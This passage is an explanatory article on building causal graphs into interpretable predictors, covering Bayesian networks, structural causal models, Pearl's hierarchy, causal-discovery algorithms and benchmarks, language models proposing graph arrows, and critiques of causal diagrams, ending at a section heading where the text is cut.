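# Interpretable models with causal structure built in

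## What it means to build a causal model into a predictor

Most predictive models in statistics and machine learning learn associations between inputs and outputs. A smaller family is built around a causal graph, a diagram without cycles in which an arrow from variable A to variable B means that A directly causes B. The model computes each variable from the variables that point to it, so it reaches its prediction through named causes. A doctor using such a model might see that it put a patient at high risk of heart disease because she smokes. The doctor could then ask what her risk would be if she stopped, or what it would be today had she never started.

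Researchers build causal models into predictors because they want predictions that a person can follow. They also want to know what would happen if something were changed, which a model of correlations does not in general tell them. These aims can easily be confused because the same diagram serves both, but they are different, since a person may be able to follow every step of a computation along a graph that gets the causes wrong.

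### Opaque, readable and causal models

An opaque or "black-box" model, such as a deep neural network, computes its output through more parameters than anyone can follow, so its users explain it afterwards with a separate tool. Two common tools, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a given prediction. Such an explanation is an approximation made from outside, and it can differ from what the model computes. Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Concept Graph Models*, repeat the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's warning that a substitute model can match a black box's predictions without sharing its structure.

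Readable models can be inspected directly. A linear regression has one coefficient for each input. A generalised additive model replaces the coefficients with curves, f(x) = f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + …, which the reader can plot. Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, points out that being readable does not make a model causal. Training rewards low prediction error, so the model can use any correlation that lowers the error. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a model that attributes a lung cancer diagnosis to both "smoker" and "cough". A reader who took both inputs for causes would wrongly conclude that reducing coughing reduces cancer.

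Building in a causal model makes a difference when someone uses the predictor to decide what to do. Suppose advertising brings visitors into a shop, and visitors buy things. A regression of sales on advertising and visitor numbers may predict sales very well. But if the manager raises the advertising figure and leaves the visitor figure unchanged, the regression forecasts sales as if the extra advertising brought nobody in. A model that follows the causal graph first recomputes visitor numbers from the new advertising budget, then computes sales from those visitor numbers.

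Zapata Gonzalez works through a five-variable example of the same form. His causal version needs a separate small model for every variable that has causes in the graph, but each takes fewer inputs than the single all-variables model and is often easier to read. He notes that a model that uses every available input, including those that merely correlate with the target, can do better when prediction is the only goal.

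The graph has to come from people who know the field, from algorithms that search data for it, or from both. Zapata Gonzalez concedes that nobody can confirm in practice that the graph is exactly right. He defends drawing one because it makes explicit the assumptions that analysts would otherwise make silently. That is a good reason to draw the graph, but it doesn't show that the arrows are correct.

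### A worked example and the formal definitions

A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patients with the same illness. Severity S is 1 for a severe case and 0 for a mild one, T is 1 if the patient gets a certain treatment, and R is 1 if the patient recovers. Severity affects both the doctors' decision to treat and the chance of recovery, and treatment affects recovery, so the causal graph has three arrows: S → T, S → R and T → R. Severity is a confounder, a common cause that can make treatment and recovery correlate even if neither affects the other.

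Half the patients are severe cases, so P(S=1) = 0.5. Doctors treat most severe patients and few mild ones, so P(T=1 | S=1) = 0.8 and P(T=1 | S=0) = 0.2. Recovery depends on both severity and treatment.

| Group | Patients | Chance of recovery | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 400 | 0.5 | 200 |
| Severe, untreated | 100 | 0.3 | 30 |
| Mild, treated | 100 | 0.9 | 90 |
| Mild, untreated | 400 | 0.8 | 320 |

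A Bayesian network consists of a graph and, for each variable, a table of its probabilities given its parents (the variables with arrows into it). The product of the tables gives the probability of any combination of values:

P(s, t, r) = P(s) × P(t | s) × P(r | t, s)

The probability that a patient has a severe case, gets treatment and recovers is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, which matches the 200 patients in the table's top row.

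The network is a *causal Bayesian network* when its arrows stand for direct causes, so that the same tables also yield the results of interventions. An *intervention*, written do(X=x), sets X to x from outside. It cuts the arrows into X and leaves every other mechanism alone, a mechanism being the table or equation that gives one variable from its direct causes. If the hospital orders treatment for everyone, the doctors' old habit P(t | s) drops out of the product and the rest stays:

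P(s, r | do(T=1)) = P(s) × P(r | T=1, s)

The rule for any graph is to delete the factor of each variable that the intervention sets and put the chosen value into the remaining factors.

Writers disagree about what the word "causal" adds to "Bayesian network". *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) compares the definitions in use. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who popularized these networks, starts from the full collection of distributions that interventions would produce, and calls a network causal relative to that collection if the deletion rule reproduces every distribution in it. Other writers call a Bayesian network causal when one may apply the rule to it, which adds nothing mathematically. According to the paper, Cohen (2022) gives the clearest version of this second definition: "A Causal Bayesian Network is a Bayesian Network with the word 'causal'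 prepended".

*Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) raises a related complaint, that the causal diagram looks exactly like the ordinary one but carries extra meaning. It proposes adding a node beside each variable to show whether the variable took its value naturally or by intervention. Pearl's relative definition seems the most useful of these for judging a model, because it makes "causal" a claim that an experiment could refute. In the hospital, that experiment would mean assigning the treatment and comparing the outcomes with the formula.

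A *structural causal model* (SCM) goes deeper than the probability tables. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as four things together: background terms U, which factors outside the model determine; the variables V that the model describes; a function for each of those variables; and a probability distribution P(U) over the background terms. Each function has the form

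vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ)

where paᵢ stands for the values of the variable's direct causes and uᵢ for its background terms. In the hospital, a patient's background terms might cover her immune system, her doctor's temperament and whatever else the three variables leave out. One SCM that reproduces the hospital's figures draws three independent numbers U_S, U_T and U_R evenly between 0 and 1 for each patient, and then sets

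S = 1 if U_S < 0.5

T = 1 if U_T < 0.2 + 0.6 × S

R = 1 if U_R is below the chance of recovery that the table gives for her T and S.

Other equations would reproduce the same figures. In all of them, chance enters only through the background terms, and fixing those terms fixes everything that happens to the patient. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* objects that Pearl's name for this construction, "probabilistic causal model", is misleading, because the relationships are deterministic and the randomness comes from variables that nobody can observe. The objection matters little for predictions and interventions, which need only the probability tables. It matters more for claims about single patients, which depend on the unobserved background terms.

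Definitions of the SCM also differ on whether the background terms must be independent of each other. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) assumes that they are mutually independent, which makes the model *Markovian*, meaning that it has no hidden common causes. Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, drop that assumption and draw a dashed two-headed arrow between any two variables whose background terms depend on each other. If nobody recorded income, and richer patients got the treatment more often and also recovered more often because of their diet, the hospital's graph would need such an arrow between T and R.

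The *structural equation model* (SEM) is the older statistical form of the same idea, usually with linear equations and often with unmeasured variables, such as an attitude that a researcher infers from questionnaire answers. For recovery it would read

R = α + βT + γS + U_R

with β as the direct effect of treatment. A linear equation is easy to read, and it is also restrictive. Treated and untreated patients differ by 0.2 in their chance of recovery among severe cases and by 0.1 among mild ones. A single β cannot equal both numbers, so the modeller would have to add a term for the product of T and S.

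### Where these models come from

Linear equations of this kind are about a century old. Pearl (2022), in *Causal Inference*, credits the geneticist Sewall Wright with first expressing mathematically, around 1920, that X causes Y and not the other way round. Wright drew "path diagrams", used them to compute the correlations that the measured variables should show, and then worked backwards from observed correlations to the strength of each arrow. When critics accused him of extracting causation from correlation, he answered that his conclusions came from combining correlations with causal assumptions. Every model in this family still relies on both.

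In 1943 the economist Trygve Haavelmo argued that an economist who writes down an equation has an experiment in mind. In 1960 Strotz and Wold simulated price fixing by deleting an equation from their model, an algebraic precursor to do(X=x). Around the same time, Blalock and Duncan brought Wright's diagrams into sociology. Jöreskog's 1975 LISREL software fitted such models to data automatically, and according to Pearl, its users forgot that the equations had a causal meaning.

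Bayesian networks were developed separately in the 1980s, as a tool for prediction and diagnosis. Pearl recalls that he and his colleagues thought they were doing statistics, although they always drew causes as parents and effects as children. He combined graphs with structural equations in his 1995 *Biometrika* paper and his book *Causality*. *The Foundations of Causal Inference* (Pearl, 2010) presents his models as a generalisation of those that econometricians and social scientists used in the 1950s and 1960s, without the requirement that equations be linear. This history is told by a participant and presents one side as the winner. The same journal issue carried interviews with James Heckman, Jamie Robins and Donald Rubin, and Pearl records fundamental disagreements with them.

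### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three kinds, which he pairs with seeing, doing and imagining. The hospital example includes one question of each kind.

A *seeing* question is about what we can infer about one variable from observing another when nobody interferes. One example is how often treated patients recover compared with untreated ones. Of the 500 treated patients, 200 severe and 90 mild cases recovered, a rate of 290 in 500, or 0.58. Of the 500 untreated patients, 30 severe and 320 mild cases recovered, a rate of 350 in 500, or 0.70. Any competent predictive model will find that treated patients recover less often, and for some purposes that is enough. For example, an insurer who knows only whether a patient was treated should expect a worse outcome if she was.

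A *doing* question asks what would happen under an intervention, such as what proportion of patients would recover if the hospital treated everyone, P(R=1 | do(T=1)), or if it treated no one. The recovery rates of 0.58 with treatment and 0.70 without it don't show whether the treatment harms patients, because the two groups differed before treatment began. Severe cases made up 80 per cent of treated patients and 20 per cent of untreated patients. Within each severity group, treated patients recovered more often, at rates of 0.5 against 0.3 for severe cases and 0.9 against 0.8 for mild ones.

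The relevant comparison for the decision depends on the direction of the arrows. If doctors respond to severity, as in the graph, then an order to treat everyone breaks that link. Severe cases again make up half of the treated patients, so the answer must adjust for severity. But if the hospital had recorded severity a week after treatment began, and the treatment itself had made some patients worse, the arrow would run from T to S. All 1,000 records could be exactly the same, yet with no hidden common causes, the drop from 0.70 to 0.58 would be the effect of the treatment. An analyst couldn't distinguish the two situations from the records alone, but could if the staff had noted when they measured severity.

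Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such ambiguity is the normal case. Their causal hierarchy theorem states, roughly, that records of what happened almost never determine the results of interventions, and that the results of interventions almost never determine what would have happened otherwise. The exceptions form a set of measure zero among all SCMs. Xia and colleagues extend the result to neural networks. They show that a model with neural networks as its mechanisms can represent any SCM over variables with finitely many values, but that a network which matches the observed data perfectly may still give wrong answers about interventions. Correcting this requires a graph, an experiment or some further assumption, not a larger network or data on more patients.

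An *imagining* question is a counterfactual, a question about what would have happened in one particular case had something been different. For example, would a severely ill patient who got the treatment and did not recover have recovered without it? *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* distinguishes counterfactual questions, which concern events that have already occurred, from intervention questions, which typically concern future outcomes.

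The probability tables cannot in general answer the question about her. They give the share of severe patients who recover with the treatment (one half) and without it (three in ten), but they don't show whether the people who would recover without treatment would also recover with it. An SCM does, because it keeps each patient's background terms and changes only the treatment. The philosopher Tim Maudlin has published doubts about whether doing questions are meaningful, and the statistician Philip Dawid has published doubts about imagining questions. Bareinboim and colleagues mention both and reply that anyone who grants that an SCM can represent a domain has already accepted that all three kinds of question are meaningful.

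### Following a model and believing its graph

One can ask all three kinds of question about the world or about a model. "What would happen to this patient if she stopped smoking?" is about the patient, while "What would the model predict if I set its variable *smoker* to 0?" is about the software. A model has *causal transparency* if a reader can trace how its variables produce its output, whether or not the world works that way. It has *causal reliability* if the structure of its reasoning matches the causal mechanisms in the world.

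Dominici and colleagues define transparency by what users can do: a model has it if they can answer doing and imagining questions about the model's behaviour. To separate this from truth about the world they describe a hypothetical model with the chain

lung cancer → smoking → heart attack

The model predicts smoking from lung cancer, and heart attack risk from smoking. It may predict well, since lung cancer is good evidence of a smoking history, and a reader can easily trace how it works. If the reader sets lung cancer to "absent", the predicted chance of smoking falls, and so does the predicted risk of a heart attack. This describes the model correctly but is useless as medicine, because removing a tumour does not turn a smoker into a non-smoker. Setting smoking to "no" misses a real effect. The predicted chance of lung cancer stays the same because the model has no arrow from smoking to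 cancer, even though people who never smoke get less lung cancer.

Transparency alone is still useful for some tasks. Dominici and colleagues describe another small model, which uses a person's gender to predict income, and income to predict the risk of a heart attack. An auditor checking whether gender influences the output needs only the model's structure, and can ask for the arrow from gender to income to be removed. The auditor doesn't need to know how gender, income and heart disease are related in the population. A doctor choosing a treatment does, because she will act on the patient rather than on the model.

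All of this requires variables that mean something to the reader. For a model that classifies photographs, asking what would happen if one pixel were darker does little to show whether the model relies on a person's gender. *Concept bottleneck models* therefore predict human-named variables, or concepts, from the raw input and compute the output from those. In their standard form, every concept feeds directly into the output and none feeds into another concept. Dominici and colleagues and De Felice and colleagues both regard this structure as too simple for most real problems and replace it with a graph among the concepts. Dominici and colleagues let training find a graph that works for prediction, and they state that it need not describe how the data arose. De Felice and colleagues try to recover the true graph by combining data with background knowledge. They too insist that transparency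 does not make a model reliable, and illustrate this with a model that uses a handwritten digit and its colour to decide whether the digit is odd or even. Anyone can see that the model uses colour, which has no bearing on whether a digit is odd or even.

With digits the error is obvious. In medicine or economics it may not be, and the usual tests of a model will not reveal it. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes two hypothetical models whose outputs match a phenomenon perfectly, though only one has an inner structure that mirrors the phenomenon. Both models score the same on accuracy and on how faithfully an explanation describes the model, because neither measure uses the phenomenon's structure. The paper also considers a modeller who admits only models with the right causal structure. In the paper's view, such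 a model can yield an explanation of the world, but the modeller has assumed the structure. This seems right, so evidence for the graph has to come from experiments, timing, or knowledge of the field rather than from a good accuracy score.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) matches each kind of question to a formal model: the ordinary Bayesian network for seeing, the causal Bayesian network for doing and the SCM for imagining, with stricter assumptions at each step. In *3 layer causal hierarchy*, Pearl writes that counterfactuals require structural equations "or properties of such models", so partial knowledge of the equations is sometimes enough. In the table below, answers about the world hold only if the graph and the other assumptions are true.

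| Model family | Questions a user can answer with it | What a reader can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque model with a later explanation | Seeing | Estimated contributions of the inputs, from a separate tool |
| Linear regression or generalised additive model | Seeing | Coefficients or curves |
| Bayesian network | Seeing | A graph of statistical dependence and the probability tables |
| Causal Bayesian network | Seeing and doing | The causal graph and the probability tables |
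| Linear SEM, read causally | Seeing, doing and imagining | The graph and one coefficient per arrow; some variables may be unmeasured |
| SCM with readable equations | Seeing, doing and imagining | The graph, each equation and the assumed distribution of the background terms |
| SCM with neural networks as mechanisms, as in Xia and colleagues | Seeing; doing and imagining where data and graph fix the answer | The graph, but not the inside of each mechanism |
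| Standard concept bottleneck model | Seeing; also what the output becomes when a user corrects a concept | The predicted concepts and, if the last step is simple, their weights |
| Concept graph model of Dominici and colleagues | All three kinds, about the model's own behaviour | The predicted concepts and the graph that training found |
| Causally reliable concept bottleneck model of De Felice and colleagues | Seeing and doing | The predicted concepts, a graph meant to match the world, and the weight on each arrow for the case at hand |

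## Getting the causal graph

Modellers need a causal graph before they can write equations or probability tables, because the graph determines which inputs each mechanism gets. They draw on experts, data and, in recent years, language models to build it. Most projects combine these sources because each tends to fail in different ways.

### Graphs from experts

An expert can often decide whether an arrow belongs in the graph by using a fact that is missing from the dataset. A nurse in the hospital example could rule out an arrow from treatment to severity by knowing that severity came first. Such knowledge takes little effort to collect, but experts start to disagree once a graph has more than a few variables.

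Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, describe how several recent studies got their causal graphs from experts. For a graph of Alzheimer's disease with 11 variables, including age, education and brain volume, researchers consulted five experts and kept every arrow that at least two of them supported. The experts' individual graphs differed substantially, and this rule can admit an arrow that three of the five left out. A graph of COVID-19 in the lungs came from repeated sessions with 7 to 12 experts. In a Swedish study of bus delays, experts listed only some arrows that must exist and some that cannot, and left the rest open. That format seems the most useful for a later search of the data, because it records which arrows the experts could not decide on.

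### What independence reveals about arrows

Data narrow the choice of graph mainly through independence. Two variables are independent if learning the value of one does not change the probabilities of the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if they are independent among cases that share the same value of that variable. When two arrows connect three variables, the arrangement of the arrows determines which independences should appear.

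| Arrangement | Example | Outer variables overall | Outer variables at a fixed value of the middle one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, A → B → C | advertising → visitors → sales | Dependent | Independent |
| Fork, A ← B → C | umbrella sales ← rain → traffic jams | Dependent | Independent |
| Collider, A → B ← C | advertising → visitors ← weather | Independent | Dependent |

The collider is the odd case. Advertising and weather are unrelated, but if a shop manager looks only at crowded days and learns that one of them was rainy, she should suspect heavy advertising, because something brought the visitors in despite the rain.

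A chain, the reversed chain and a fork all imply the same independences. Graphs that imply the same independences are *Markov equivalent*, and all the graphs equivalent to a given one form its Markov equivalence class. With no hidden common causes, two graphs belong to the same class if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders among those whose outer variables are not linked. The hospital's graph of severity, treatment and recovery links every pair, so it implies no independences. All six acyclic ways of directing its three arrows are equivalent, which is why the records could not show whether severity came before treatment.

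Inferring a graph from independences also requires assuming *faithfulness*, which means that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. Suppose advertising raises sales by bringing in visitors but also annoys people, which directly lowers sales by exactly the same amount. Advertising and sales would then look independent. An analyst who assumed faithfulness would drop the link between them and treat visitors as a collider, concluding that sales cause visitors. Exact cancellation is improbable, but Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, point out that faithfulness cannot be tested.

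Hidden common causes also make the causal graph harder to find. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie, 2023) gives the example of the correlation between smoking and cancer, which could come from the chain smoking → tar in the lungs → cancer, or from a genetic factor that makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer.

### Searching by tests and by scores

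The *PC algorithm*, which takes its name from the first names of Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, searches for a graph by testing independences. Suppose a shop has daily records of advertising, weather, visitors and sales, and that the true graph has the arrows advertising → visitors, weather → visitors and visitors → sales. PC would proceed as follows:

1. It starts with an undirected link between every pair of variables, six in all.
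2. It finds that advertising and weather are independent and removes the link between them.
3. It finds that, among days with the same number of visitors, sales do not depend on advertising or on weather. It removes those two links, so visitors now have a link to each of the other variables and no other links remain.
4. Advertising and weather were independent without holding visitors fixed. Only a collider fits that, so both arrows must point into visitors.
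5. If the last arrow ran from sales to visitors, then advertising and sales would also have been independent without holding visitors fixed. They were not, so the arrow runs from visitors to sales.

Here the tests recover every arrow. If the shop had not recorded the weather, PC would have stopped with two undirected links, leaving three possible graphs: the chain in either direction and the fork. Recording one more cause of visitors therefore determines the direction of arrows that don't involve the weather.

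Every step relies on a statistical test that can go wrong in a finite sample, and later steps build on earlier ones. Kitson and Constantinou (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, report that inconsistent test results sometimes leave PC with a mix of arrows and undirected links that cannot be completed into an acyclic graph.

*Greedy equivalence search* (GES) gives each candidate graph a score instead. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises complexity:

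score = log-likelihood − ½ × k × ln(n)

Here k is the number of parameters and n the number of rows. GES starts with no arrows and keeps adding the arrow that raises the score most. When no addition helps, it removes arrows for as long as removal raises the score. Equivalent graphs get equal scores, so GES moves between equivalence classes rather than between single graphs.

With linear equations and 1,000 days of records, each additional arrow in the shop's graph carries a penalty of ½ × ln(1,000), or about 3.5 points. The arrow from visitors to sales improves the fit by far more than that. Once visitors are in the model, an arrow directly from advertising to sales barely improves the fit, so GES leaves it out. If the assumptions hold and the data are unlimited, PC and GES both find the correct equivalence class, but neither can identify which graph in that class is the true one.

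### When both directions fit equally well

The smallest example of this limit has two variables. Let X and Y follow a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and with a correlation of 0.5. One model that fits is

X = U_X, Y = 0.5X + U_Y

where U_X has variance 1 and U_Y has variance 0.75. Another is

Y = U_Y, X = 0.5Y + U_X

where U_Y has variance 1 and U_X has variance 0.75. In each model the background terms are independent and Gaussian. Both produce exactly the same joint distribution, so every possible dataset is as likely under one as under the other. Yet they disagree about interventions. Setting X to 1 moves the mean of Y to 0.5 in the first model. In the second it leaves the mean of Y at 0, because the intervention cuts the only arrow. A million more rows would not help.

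Further assumptions can break the tie. *LiNGAM*, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model of Shimizu and colleagues (2006), assumes linear equations, no hidden common causes and background terms that are not Gaussian. An example shows why the last condition matters. Suppose X and U are each +1 or −1, decided by separate coin tosses, and Y = X + U. The best line for predicting Y from X is Y = X, and its error is U, which is independent of X. The best line for predicting X from Y is X = 0.5Y, and its error is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, but +1 or −1 when Y is 0. The size of this error depends on Y, which shows that this direction is wrong. If X and U were Gaussian, the error would be independent of the predictor in both directions.

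*Additive noise models* extend this idea to nonlinear relationships. In these models, the effect is a nonlinear function of the cause plus noise that is independent of the cause. Usually, only a fit in the true direction leaves an error independent of the input variable, even when the noise is Gaussian. If neither direction leaves an independent error, the model is wrong for that pair of variables. If one direction does, the conclusion still depends on there being no hidden common cause.

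*NOTEARS*, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2018, changes how the search works. It puts the strength of every possible arrow into a matrix W and minimises the squared prediction error,

(1/n) ‖X − XW‖² subject to tr(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0

where X now stands for the whole data table, d is the number of variables and W∘W squares each entry of W. The left side of the constraint adds up the strength of all the loops in the graph, so it equals zero only when there are none. Because it varies smoothly, a computer can adjust all the arrows at once by gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, instead of adding and removing them one by one.

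This makes the search more convenient, but it adds no new evidence about direction, and squared error depends on the units of measurement. In the Gaussian example, either direction leaves a total unexplained variance of 1 + 0.75 = 1.75. Recording Y in units half as large doubles every value and raises its variance to 4. The arrow X → Y then leaves 1 + 3 = 4 and the arrow Y → X leaves 4 + 0.75 = 4.75, so minimising squared error favours X → Y. Doubling X instead would favour Y → X, even though neither change of units affects what causes what.

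### From simulated benchmarks to real data

Researchers usually test these methods on simulated data because they know the true graph. NOTEARS did remarkably well on such tests, and Reisach and colleagues traced its success to the way variance tends to grow from cause to effect in the simulated data. If A causes B through B = wA + N, where N is independent noise, the variance of B is w² times the variance of A, plus the variance of N. Typical simulations draw the size of w evenly between 0.5 and 2, so two thirds of the arrows have a size above 1, and for those arrows the effect must vary more than the cause. These increases accumulate along each path.

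Reisach and colleagues measured how often a directed path leads from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. The average was above 0.94 in their simulations, where chance would give 0.5. They wrote a deliberately crude method that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. It performed as well as NOTEARS and a similar method, GOLEM. When they rescaled every variable to the same variance, NOTEARS did far worse and the crude method did no better than a random ordering. On a real dataset of protein signals in cells, the same measure was 0.57, close to chance. Rescaling does not fully fix the simulations, because in a simulated chain the correlations between neighbouring variables tend to grow in the causal direction.

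Newer benchmarks include real data. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 methods on 1,200 simulated models and on 13 real tables with published graphs. Its main measure, F1, combines the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found, and a perfect score is 1. Several of the methods are neural networks pretrained on large collections of causal models, so they output a graph for a new table directly. *TabCausal* (2026) introduces one of these networks and also gives scores for older methods on 13 tables from the same sources. The table below takes the simulated scores from *CausalArena*, and all of its figures are for data without interventions.

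| Method | F1 on simulated models | F1 on 13 real tables | Origin of the real-data score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDFM (pretrained) | 0.42 | 0.39 | Li and colleagues |
| TabCausal (pretrained) | 0.50 | 0.34 | Li and colleagues |
| FoundCause (pretrained) | 0.62 | 0.21 | Li and colleagues |
| Random order, then regression | 0.28 | 0.24 | *TabCausal* |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.18 | *TabCausal* |
| LiNGAM | 0.21 | 0.13 | *TabCausal* |

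The best method on simulated data lost two thirds of its score on real data, and PC and LiNGAM had lower F1 scores than a control that orders the variables at random. F1 somewhat understates their accuracy relative to the control, which finds more true arrows because it draws many more arrows overall. Matching the published graph would take 60 added, deleted or reversed arrows for the control, 29 for PC and 24 for LiNGAM. Even so, graphs of this quality are too inaccurate to use in a medical or business model without checking them.

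Li and colleagues found that, on simulated models with 30 variables, most of the improvement from more data came between 100 and 1,000 rows, and scores flattened after 2,000. On the seven real tables that include interventions, TabCausal did best when it could use the interventions, with an F1 of 0.46.

Part of the shortfall may come from the reference graphs themselves. Li and colleagues caution that the published graphs come from experts or from experiments of varying strength, and that nobody has independently verified them. The Causal Chambers are an exception. In these laboratory devices, such as a light tunnel and a wind tunnel, a computer sets some variables and sensors record the rest. The light tunnel's graph follows from the device's known physics, as *FoundCause* (2026) explains, but there is no such reference graph for patients or markets.

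A pretrained method may score well on a benchmark because the benchmark's simulated models resemble those in the method's training data. Li and colleagues therefore hold back half of their simulated models for later rounds.

### Asking a language model

A language model is trained on a lot of text about causes and effects, so it can suggest arrows for the graph without any data on the variables. The simplest procedure is to ask the model, for every ordered pair of variables (A, B), whether A directly causes B.

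Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, did this with 12 openly available models of 4 to 72 billion parameters, using about 2.5 million queries on six published graphs. The models proposed far too many arrows. They answered yes for 28.2 per cent of unrelated or loosely related pairs, for 36.0 per cent of pairs where the true arrow runs the other way, and for 40.0 per cent of pairs where A affects B only through something else. An error of this last kind would be an arrow from exposure to a virus straight to a positive test, bypassing the infection. In more than 80 per cent of their wrong answers about reversed and indirect links, the models stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100. Agreement across differently worded prompts was a better guide than stated confidence. When Kumar and colleagues kept only the arrows that at least four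 of five prompts supported, the larger models' share of correct arrows rose from 25 to 33 per cent.

Kitson and Constantinou report much better results on direction. They asked three inexpensive commercial models to produce whole graphs for 26 published networks, then compared these with the graphs that PC and two score-based methods learned from simulated data.

| Source | True arrows found | Direction correct, among arrows found |
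|---|---|---|
| Language models | 60% | 96% |
| Data-driven methods | 80% | 77% |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Kumar and colleagues mostly asked about the two directions separately, so a model could output yes for both, whereas Kitson and Constantinou scored only the direction a model gave to the true links it had found. Of their models' false arrows, 31 per cent were indirect effects and only 7 per cent were reversals. A language model therefore seems more useful for directing a link that the data support than for deciding whether the link exists. An equal-weight average of the two sources beat the better one on 22 of the 26 networks, by 0.056 in F1 on average. De Felice and colleagues use a similar combination for their concept models.

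Some of this success could be memorization, because many of the test networks have been on the internet for decades. Srivastava and colleagues gave GPT-4 a network's name and variables and asked for the arrows. It reproduced three small networks perfectly, including *Asia*, an eight-variable model of lung disease from 1988. Its F1 was between 0.36 and 0.49 on larger networks, and 0 on four graphs from studies published after its training data ended. With a prompting method designed for building graphs, a language model reached 0.93 on *Asia* and 0.54 on the new Alzheimer's graph. Using its answer to guide PC raised the Alzheimer's score to 0.67.

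Other checks also point to memorisation of *Asia*. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) asked a small OpenAI model to list the arrows of five networks from their names, and found strong signs of memorisation for *Asia* and few or none for the other four. Kumar and colleagues flagged possible familiarity only for a version of *Asia*. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) argues that its method does not depend on memorised networks, because a model that saw only variable names did badly on the large networks. On *Alarm*, a patient-monitoring network with 46 arrows, the model's graph needed about 44 corrections, compared with 46 for an empty graph. But in the same test the model produced a perfect graph for *Asia*, as one would expect if it had memorised that network.

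Kitson and Constantinou tried to prevent recall by disguising the names, so that "asia" became "endemic_travel". However, the language model that wrote the disguises and descriptions was shown the original network, and they accept that some causal hints may have slipped through. Recall therefore explains the best scores on the small, famous networks, but probably not the whole ability to direct arrows. A correct remembered fact is still useful to a modeller, but such facts will be least available where the science is new, which is where she most needs help. None of these studies used the strongest models of 2026, so their error rates may not apply to those models.

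### How a wrong graph shows itself

A modeller can test a finished graph against the independences it implies. The shop's graph implies that advertising and sales are independent among days with the same number of visitors. If the records show otherwise, the graph is missing an arrow, there is a hidden common cause, or someone measured the visitors badly. In a large graph, some of these tests will fail by chance. Eulig and colleagues (2025) therefore compare the number of failures with the number they get after shuffling the graph's variable names. If the shuffled graphs fail about as many tests, the original contains little information about the data.

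Another warning sign is instability across subsets of variables or across samples. Faller and colleagues (2024) run a discovery method on different subsets of the variables and check whether the resulting graphs can all be parts of one larger graph. When Kitson and Constantinou combined graphs from repeated samples and three methods, nearly a fifth of the links had conflicting directions. Stability alone proves little, though, because a method that sorts variables by variance will give the same wrong answer every time.

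Experiments are the most demanding test. In the Gaussian example, setting X to 1 and measuring Y distinguishes two models that no amount of passive data could. The protein dataset that Reisach and colleagues used allows such a check because the biologists who collected it also intervened on the cells. According to the survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), no other standard benchmark network allows this.

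These tests can rule graphs out, but they cannot prove a graph true. Every graph in an equivalence class passes the same independence tests, and the hospital's graph passes them trivially because it implies no independences. A graph with hidden common causes may fit just as well as one without. An experiment in which changing X changes Y shows that X affects Y, but not whether the effect is direct or whether arrows elsewhere in the graph are correct. The choice among the graphs that pass depends on knowledge from outside the data.

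### Whether anyone should believe a causal graph

Some critics think the resulting graphs imply more than anyone knows. The statistician Philip Dawid argued in *Beware of the DAG!* (2010) that a graph drawn from data represents only conditional independences. Reading its arrows as causes requires a further assumption about what interventions would do, and observational data cannot supply it.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright doubts the rules that connect causes with independences. She imagines a factory whose process yields a chemical on 80 per cent of occasions and a pollutant on exactly the same occasions. The process causes both, so the rule for a fork implies that they are independent once we know the process ran, but they are not. Defenders of graphs answer that some unrecorded event inside the process must determine the outcome, and that adding it to the graph restores the rule. Cartwright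 replies that if the process is truly random, there may be no such event. She also questions whether one can always change one mechanism without changing the others, an assumption built into the definition of an intervention.

The economist Guido Imbens raised a more practical worry in a 2020 article comparing graphs with other approaches to causation. He doubts that researchers can credibly specify a large graph, especially the arrows they leave out. The Alzheimer's graph, for example, has 11 variables, which form 55 pairs, and only 19 of those pairs have an arrow. By leaving out the other 36, the experts made 36 claims that neither variable directly affects the other, though they could not agree on the arrows they did draw. Economists often prefer to study a single effect in a setting where people got the treatment almost at random, because then they have far fewer claims to defend.

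The usual reply, which Zapata Gonzalez gives, is that a graph exposes assumptions that other models leave implicit. Given a graph, the shop manager's colleagues could point to a missing arrow from advertising to visitors, which her regression would not have shown them.

This reply works well against models that hide their assumptions, but less well against Imbens, because the studies he favours also state their assumptions and need fewer of them. It does not answer Dawid or Cartwright, who doubt the assumptions themselves. But a modeller can compute the answer under every graph that the experts and the data leave open, rather than relying on one, and see whether the disputed arrows matter. For the two Gaussian variables, the effect of raising X by 1 is either 0 or 0.5 depending on the graph, and for the hospital's patients the answer changes from benefit to harm.

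## Checking whether the data can answer an intervention question

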